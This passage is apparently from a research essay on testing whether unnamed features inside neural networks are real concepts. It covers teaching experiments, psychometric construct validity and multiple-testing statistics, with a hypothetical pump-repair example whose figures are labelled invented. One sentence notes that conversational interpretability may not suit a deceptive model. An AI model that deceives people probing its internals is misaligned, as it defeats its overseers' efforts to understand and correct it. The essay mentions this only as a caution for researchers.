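People seem to have learned to recognise the images that activate the unit most strongly without learning what it responds to in general. Another possible explanation is that moderate activations reflect a different concept from extreme ones, which would make the reference images misleading. This seems less likely, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tapered off smoothly rather than forming separate clusters.

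Researchers would probably have to reserve this test for their best candidates. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in one older network would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing all 73,728 features in the dictionary from the random-direction experiments would cost about $260,000.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose adding conversation to this kind of test. In agentic interpretability, a language model tracks what a person already understands and actively helps them understand the model better over several turns. It could give examples of a concept, set quizzes and adjust the next lesson to the person's mistakes.

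Kim and colleagues define a machine concept as any property whose value the machine determines, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". For a concept $f$, a new input $x$ and the machine's output $y$, the person predicts a value $\hat c$, and the researcher compares it with the true value $c=f(x,y)$. If nobody can look up a concept's value, they suggest testing the concept through a practical task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating improves.

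Prediction is a good test of content because researchers can check people's predictions against the activations without naming the concept, but they have to choose the test inputs carefully. If neuron 1383 fires on 2% of inputs, someone who always predicts that it won't fire will be right 98% of the time on a random sample. The definition of a machine concept is also so broad that it includes the activity along a random direction. A person who learned to predict that activity would have learned something true about the machine, but not a concept that the network uses.

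Conversation makes controlled experiments harder because each person's answers change the next lesson, so no two participants receive quite the same teaching. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, to save time and money. In the circuit experiment, however, models' ratings failed to predict whether people would benefit. Those models served as judges rather than learners, but the result is still a reason for caution. Kim and colleagues also warn that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and that the approach may be unsuitable for a deceptive model.

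### Which comparison each design needs

People's scores can rise because of practice, extra attention or the examples alone, so each kind of experiment needs a comparison that would show the same rise if one of these were the cause.

| What participants receive | Comparison needed | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A machine's explanation of a rule | People who study the same examples without it | They could have learned the rule by themselves |
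| Demonstrations passed down from machines | Populations with only human demonstrators | Practice and copying improve scores anyway |
| Training on newly found visual features | People who receive equally long training on features that don't predict the outcome | Practice or greater care improves judgement |
| Images that activate a unit | People who see no reference images, and people who see references for a random direction | The test images give away the answer, or any direction is about as easy to learn |
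| Conversation with a model | People who spend the same time on the same examples without the model | The examples did the teaching |

The comparison with irrelevant features resembles the AlphaZero control in which student networks learned from random positions. To test an unnamed concept, researchers should put a random direction through the same steps as the real candidate, including the search for good examples and the preparation of a lesson. Otherwise the real candidate may score higher only because its lesson was better.

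### Why a failed lesson doesn't refute a concept

A lesson can fail because the explanation is too long, the learners lack some earlier concept, or the experiment has too few participants to detect the benefit. The halving strategy is a real idea that people didn't learn. Brinkmann and colleagues give a more extreme example, AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Its success shows that it has captured something about proteins, but its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

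Researchers can learn more from a failure to teach an unnamed concept if they also teach a known concept of similar difficulty in the same way. If people learn neither, the teaching is probably at fault. If they learn only the known one, the unnamed candidate is more doubtful, although it may be harder than the researchers thought.

### How a correlated cue can produce success

People can also pass a test by learning something that usually accompanies the concept. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) gives the example of dog eyes and dog faces, which nearly always appear together. If a unit responds only to the eyes, a person who thinks it responds to faces will still make correct predictions on most photographs. If the two ideas lead to different predictions on 10% of the test images, someone who applied the wrong idea perfectly would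 score 90%, and could outscore someone who learned the right idea but applied it carelessly.

The network game has a similar weakness. The researchers used only networks in which a player who always prefers a loss does at least as well as one who always takes the largest gain. So a participant could have learned to take losses whenever possible, without realising that losses are worthwhile only because of where they lead. The researchers could have tested for this by adding some networks in which certain losses lead nowhere useful.

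Such conflict cases are easy to design when people can state both ideas. For an unnamed unit, researchers can create them by altering images without first deciding what the unit responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, people see two altered versions of an image and choose which one activates the unit more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a similar test with 191 people, including a group that saw no visualisations. In one image of each pair, the researchers covered the part that reduced the unit's activation most when hidden.

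Someone who has only learned what kind of scene the unit prefers will find this test hard, because both images show the same scene. In the 2021 experiment, people did better than chance with every kind of reference image. Synthetic images helped much more than having no references, but not much more than alternatives such as natural photographs. Covering a patch makes the image unnatural, which could itself change the unit's response. For the most promising candidates, researchers could also search for unedited photographs for which participants wrongly predict the network's response, and use those to find out which cue people had learned instead.

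## Combining kinds of evidence for one candidate concept

Researchers can test an unnamed feature by repeating the search that found it, measuring the effect of ablating it, checking whether a rule for it predicts new data, or trying to teach it to people. Each test supports a different claim about the feature, and each can succeed for the wrong reason. Psychologists have a similar problem with anxiety and intelligence, because they have no direct measurement of either to check a questionnaire against. In the 1950s they developed ways to combine evidence from several imperfect measures.

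### What psychologists do without a direct measure

A typing test is easy to validate because an employer can compare the scores with how fast people type at work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with quantities that have no adequate standard of this kind. They call such a quantity a construct, an attribute that researchers propose to explain test scores. They define a construct by the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and they call these laws a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores relate to other observations as the network predicts.

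Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness, with how badly people think under electric shock, and with scores on an existing anxiety scale. In their example, these correlations are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.68. If it measures ambition, the scores should rise with social class and career aims, but in the example those correlations are negligible. Each result has other explanations, but few of them fit all the results.

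A construct in such a network doesn't need an everyday name. Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist L. L. Thurstone on the "second space factor", a component of spatial ability. Thurstone saw no point in asking judges to rate people on it, because their ratings would ordinarily be worthless as a standard. People can apparently also predict what goes with a construct before they can define it. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale that other psychologists developed on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores were common among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and high school dropouts. Clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed this, yet Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a short description that covers both the hunters and the actors.

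Combined evidence can also correct the measure it started from. People first judged temperature by how hot things felt. They came to place some trust in thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with that sense, and then found that thermometers gave more regular results. Now people trust the thermometer when the two disagree. An unnamed feature starts as the only record of its concept, but it could be corrected in the same way. If a rule derived from the feature later predicts outside events better than the feature does, researchers have reason to say that the feature makes mistakes.

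One weakness of this approach is that when a prediction fails, either the measure or the theory behind the prediction may be wrong. A new construct also has few known connections, so its meaning is only loosely fixed. Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends the approach for tests of language models but says that a network is hard to build for something as complex as reasoning. It may be even harder to build for an unnamed feature, since nobody has a theory of the concept to start from.

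### Agreement between methods that differ

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. By this standard, finding a feature again with a new random seed shows reliability. Ablation and steering are also less independent than they seem, because both edit the activations along the same direction. A feature that joins two unrelated directions could pass both tests.

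Besides agreeing with other measures of the same thing, a measure must disagree with measures of different things. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, based on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. They correlated 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test, even when the methods differed. These correlations provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

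A shared method can also create agreement by itself. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting. Measurements of hunger from two different devices correlated only 0.48. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several traits with several methods. Measures of the same trait should correlate more highly than measures of different traits, even when the same method measures the different traits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks, and researchers can apply them to internal features too.

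An extra test helps most when it catches worthless candidates that the existing tests miss. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. One test of a simplified model of a changing system is whether it can predict its own future states. A model that represents every state as zero does this perfectly but describes nothing about the system, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A different test, which checks whether the model preserves measurements chosen beforehand, rejected it on all 129.

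The same paper examined autoencoder features that are unusually active just before a particular token. For 45% of 405 such features, ablation on separate data harmed predictions of that token clearly more than other predictions. Only 0.5% of control features with similar activity passed this test, so the original association was informative but often had no matching effect. To check how often the test misses real effects, the researchers also ablated directions they had built to influence each token. In the smaller of their two language models, the test detected 90% of these directions but only 40% of the features, so missed effects probably explain few of the failures. In the larger model, the built directions often did not work as intended, so the failures there are hard to interpret.

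### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, a network uses sound recordings of industrial pumps to predict which ones will need repair within a month. An autoencoder finds a feature that engineers can't describe. The researchers choose it using recordings from one factory, then write down four tests and their pass marks before collecting any more data.

To test whether the feature is stable, they train 20 new autoencoders from different random starts and look for a feature with nearly the same directions and the same effect when ablated. To test whether the model uses the feature, they ablate it on new recordings and compare the resulting change in the predicted chance of repair with the changes from 200 matched controls.

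To test whether the feature refers to something real in the pumps, the researchers train a separate program to imitate the feature from the raw sound, then freeze the program. They apply it to 400 pumps at two other factories, where engineers open every pump and measure the wear on its bearings. The network never had these measurements. The researchers compare pumps of similar age and loudness, so that neither can explain a match between the program's output and the wear.

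To test content, they assign 120 people at random to two lessons. One group hears recordings that activate the feature strongly or weakly. The other group gets an equally long lesson on a random direction. Everyone then hears 50 new pairs of recordings and picks the recording in each pair that activates the feature more.

| Test | Invented result | Altered result | Claim that loses its support |
|---|---|---|---|
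| Repeated discovery | Found in 18 of 20 new runs | 3 of 20 | Stability |
| Ablation | 3.0 points, against at most 1.1 for any control | 0.5 points | Use |
| Fixed rule at new factories | AUROC of 0.70 for bearing wear | 0.51 | Reference to the world |
| Teaching trial | 71% correct, against 54% in the other group | 55%, against 54% | Content that people can learn |

The original results support all four claims. The 95% interval for the share of new runs that find the concept again is about 68% to 99%, and the interval for the AUROC is about 0.65 to 0.75. If individual scores in the teaching trial have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the benefit of the lesson is between about 13 and 21 points.

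Suppose only the first row changes, and just three of the 20 new runs contain the feature. The network still depends on this direction, people can still learn it, and the rule still predicts wear. But the direction may be one of many equally good ways to divide the same region of activation space, so the researchers shouldn't call it the network's own concept.

A weak ablation effect is harder to interpret. An effect of 0.5 points would be no larger than that of a strong control, so it would not support the claim that the network uses the feature. However, other features may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering because adding a signal works even if several features share a role. Steering would show that later layers can respond to the direction, but the researchers would still need to show that those layers respond to it on ordinary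 recordings.

If the rule fails at the new factories, the feature might respond to a hum in the original factory's recording equipment. Suppose the badly maintained pumps there also happened to have the noisiest microphones. The hum would then improve the network's predictions, every new autoencoder would find it, and people could learn to hear it. The feature would pass three of the four tests while detecting microphone noise instead of a property of the pumps. Averaging the four results would hide the failed test, so researchers should report each result separately.

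If people can't learn the concept from the lesson but the other tests succeed, the feature may still have definite content. Suppose the output of the program trained to imitate the feature correlates with it at 0.85 on new recordings. Then another model has learned the concept, although people haven't. The claim that the feature has definite content would fail entirely only if the program couldn't learn the concept either.

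A candidate concept that passes every test may still be a familiar one. Pump engineers, for example, know about cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse when the inlet pressure is too low. If the feature detects cavitation, lowering the inlet pressure should raise its activation. If the activation did not rise, that would count against this explanation, just as the missing link with social class counted against ambition.

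Campbell and Fiske's comparison can rule out loudness in a similar way. Suppose the listeners rate new recordings twice, once for the pattern they were taught and once for loudness, and the researchers compare both sets of ratings with two features inside the network.

| Listeners' ratings | Correlation with the candidate feature | Correlation with a known loudness feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern from the lesson | 0.60 | 0.20 |
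| Loudness | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two features correlate 0.30 with each other, and the two sets of ratings correlate 0.35. The candidate passes because the agreement of 0.60 is higher than all four correlations between different concepts. If the features had correlated 0.85, and ratings of the pattern had correlated 0.70 with the loudness feature, loudness alone could explain the agreement, since 0.85 × 0.70 is about 0.60. People would still get 71% of the pairs right, but they would have learned to hear loudness rather than the pattern.

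Cronbach and Meehl would rather estimate how valid a measure is than declare it valid. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. If the researchers define the concept as independent of loudness, the feature's correlation of 0.30 with loudness means that at least 9% of its variation is irrelevant to the concept. Its correlation of 0.60 with the listeners' responses suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The 36% is tentative because something irrelevant to the concept could influence both the feature and the listeners.

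### Choosing one feature from thousands

The pump researchers tested one feature, but they chose it from a large dictionary. If someone tests 16,000 inert features at the 5% level, about 800 will pass by chance. Repeating the test on new data would leave about 40 of these, and a second repeat on more new data would leave about two. Repeating the test on the original data would remove none of them.

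The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 16,000 features must pass at about 0.0003%. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it rejects many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted features that are false. If 100 features pass at a level of 0.0625%, roughly 10% of them are probably false, because chance alone would produce about ten passes among 16,000 inert features.

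*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) applies this procedure to all 16,384 features of a dictionary, with a false discovery rate of 0.1%. It also discards features that are usually most active at the edges of a protein region, because they probably respond to where the researchers cut the sequence. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove these features, because this kind of artefact gives the same result every time.

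*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) pairs each feature with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has similar correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. A classifier takes both as input, and the method selects features that are more useful to the classifier than their copies by some margin. Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 very active features for predicting the sentiment of film reviews. With 129 features selected, the estimated false discovery rate is below 10% if at most 11 copies are more useful than their features by the same margin. The method needs labels for the outcome but not for the features, so it could work for unnamed ones.

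A feature can fail because another feature already supplies its information, or because it has nothing to do with film reviews, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. The guarantee also depends on modelling the features' joint distribution correctly. Enkhbayar used a bell-shaped approximation, but autoencoder values can't be negative and are often exactly zero.

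Researchers can avoid most of the correction by choosing a candidate on one set of data and testing it once on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses one set to train the autoencoder, another to interpret its features and a third to ablate them.

Researchers also make an error if they check the results as they come in and stop when they look good. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Anytime-valid tests avoid this by using e-values, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. In the sequential version, researchers can stop as soon as the e-value reaches 20 and have at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

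An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose the pump researchers start with a stake of 1. On each new recording, they bet a fifth of their stake that ablating the candidate will have a larger effect than ablating its strongest control. A win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so they gain nothing on average if the candidate wins half the time. If it wins 70% of the time, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 50 recordings. A Bonferroni correction for 16,000 candidates raises the target from 20 to 320,000, which takes only about 210 recordings.

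Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies this approach to experiments that edit a network's activations. In one GPT-2 experiment, Asiaee copied the activity of a 13-part circuit from intact prompts into altered ones. About 100 prompts were enough to certify that this restored at least 90% of the original behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 under a simpler anytime-valid method. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction for scans of many components and leaves e-value control of the false discovery rate to future work.

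None of these methods fixes a poor choice of controls. Inert features differ in how much they disturb the output, and the strongest of 16,000 will still be strong on new recordings. About one inert feature in 201 will have a larger effect than all 200 of its controls, so the whole dictionary will contain about 80 of them. If the pump researchers had picked their candidate for its large effect, they would need to compare it with the best candidates from random dictionaries instead of with the 200 controls.

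### Where human judgement remains

A more basic objection is that no procedure can validate an intervention unless a person judges what it means. Causal methods require well-defined variables but can't supply or check the definitions. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2016 that whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change, since dieting and illness affect health differently. Similarly, "this feature makes the model truthful" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as truthful, and people check that decision by looking at examples.

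Past interpretability research gives the objection some support. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to locate factual knowledge in particular layers of a language model. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that these locations didn't predict which layers were best to edit. Better interventions might not end such disputes if researchers disagree about what "where a fact is stored" means.

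One remedy is to describe each variable in plain language, have people check the labels on a sample of cases, and publish the labelling procedure. This would work for truthfulness but not for a concept that nobody can describe.

Prediction and teaching partly answer the objection, because researchers can score both without a name. In the pump example, a listener is correct if they choose the recording with the higher activation, and an instrument measures the wear on a bearing. Nobody has to judge whether the listener has understood the concept or whether an example looks right. The scores could show that the objection is wrong about this part of validation, even if people never agree on a name for the feature.

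Researchers still have to use judgement to choose inputs, outcomes and controls, and choosing inputs includes deciding which interventions to sample. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits, with 256 units instead of 512 in one layer. The two networks agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, and Asiaee says that the statistics can't show whether the chosen measure captures the mechanism of interest.

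The outcome matters as much. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation supported 45% of the features, while activating each feature where it is normally silent supported 65%. For the pumps, somebody chose bearing wear as the relevant outcome rather than, say, electricity use. The choice of controls also reflects what people already suspect. The researchers matched pumps on age and loudness because they knew these might matter, but they couldn't match on a confounder nobody had thought of.

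If researchers publish these choices before the test, other people can dispute them more easily than a private impression of what a feature means. Cronbach and Meehl expected such disputes. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can validate a test for one and not the other. Cronbach and Meehl thought anyone who rejects the theory behind a test has to validate the test again under their own theory. An engineer who cares about electricity use could do this with the pump feature by applying the same frozen rule to a different measurement.
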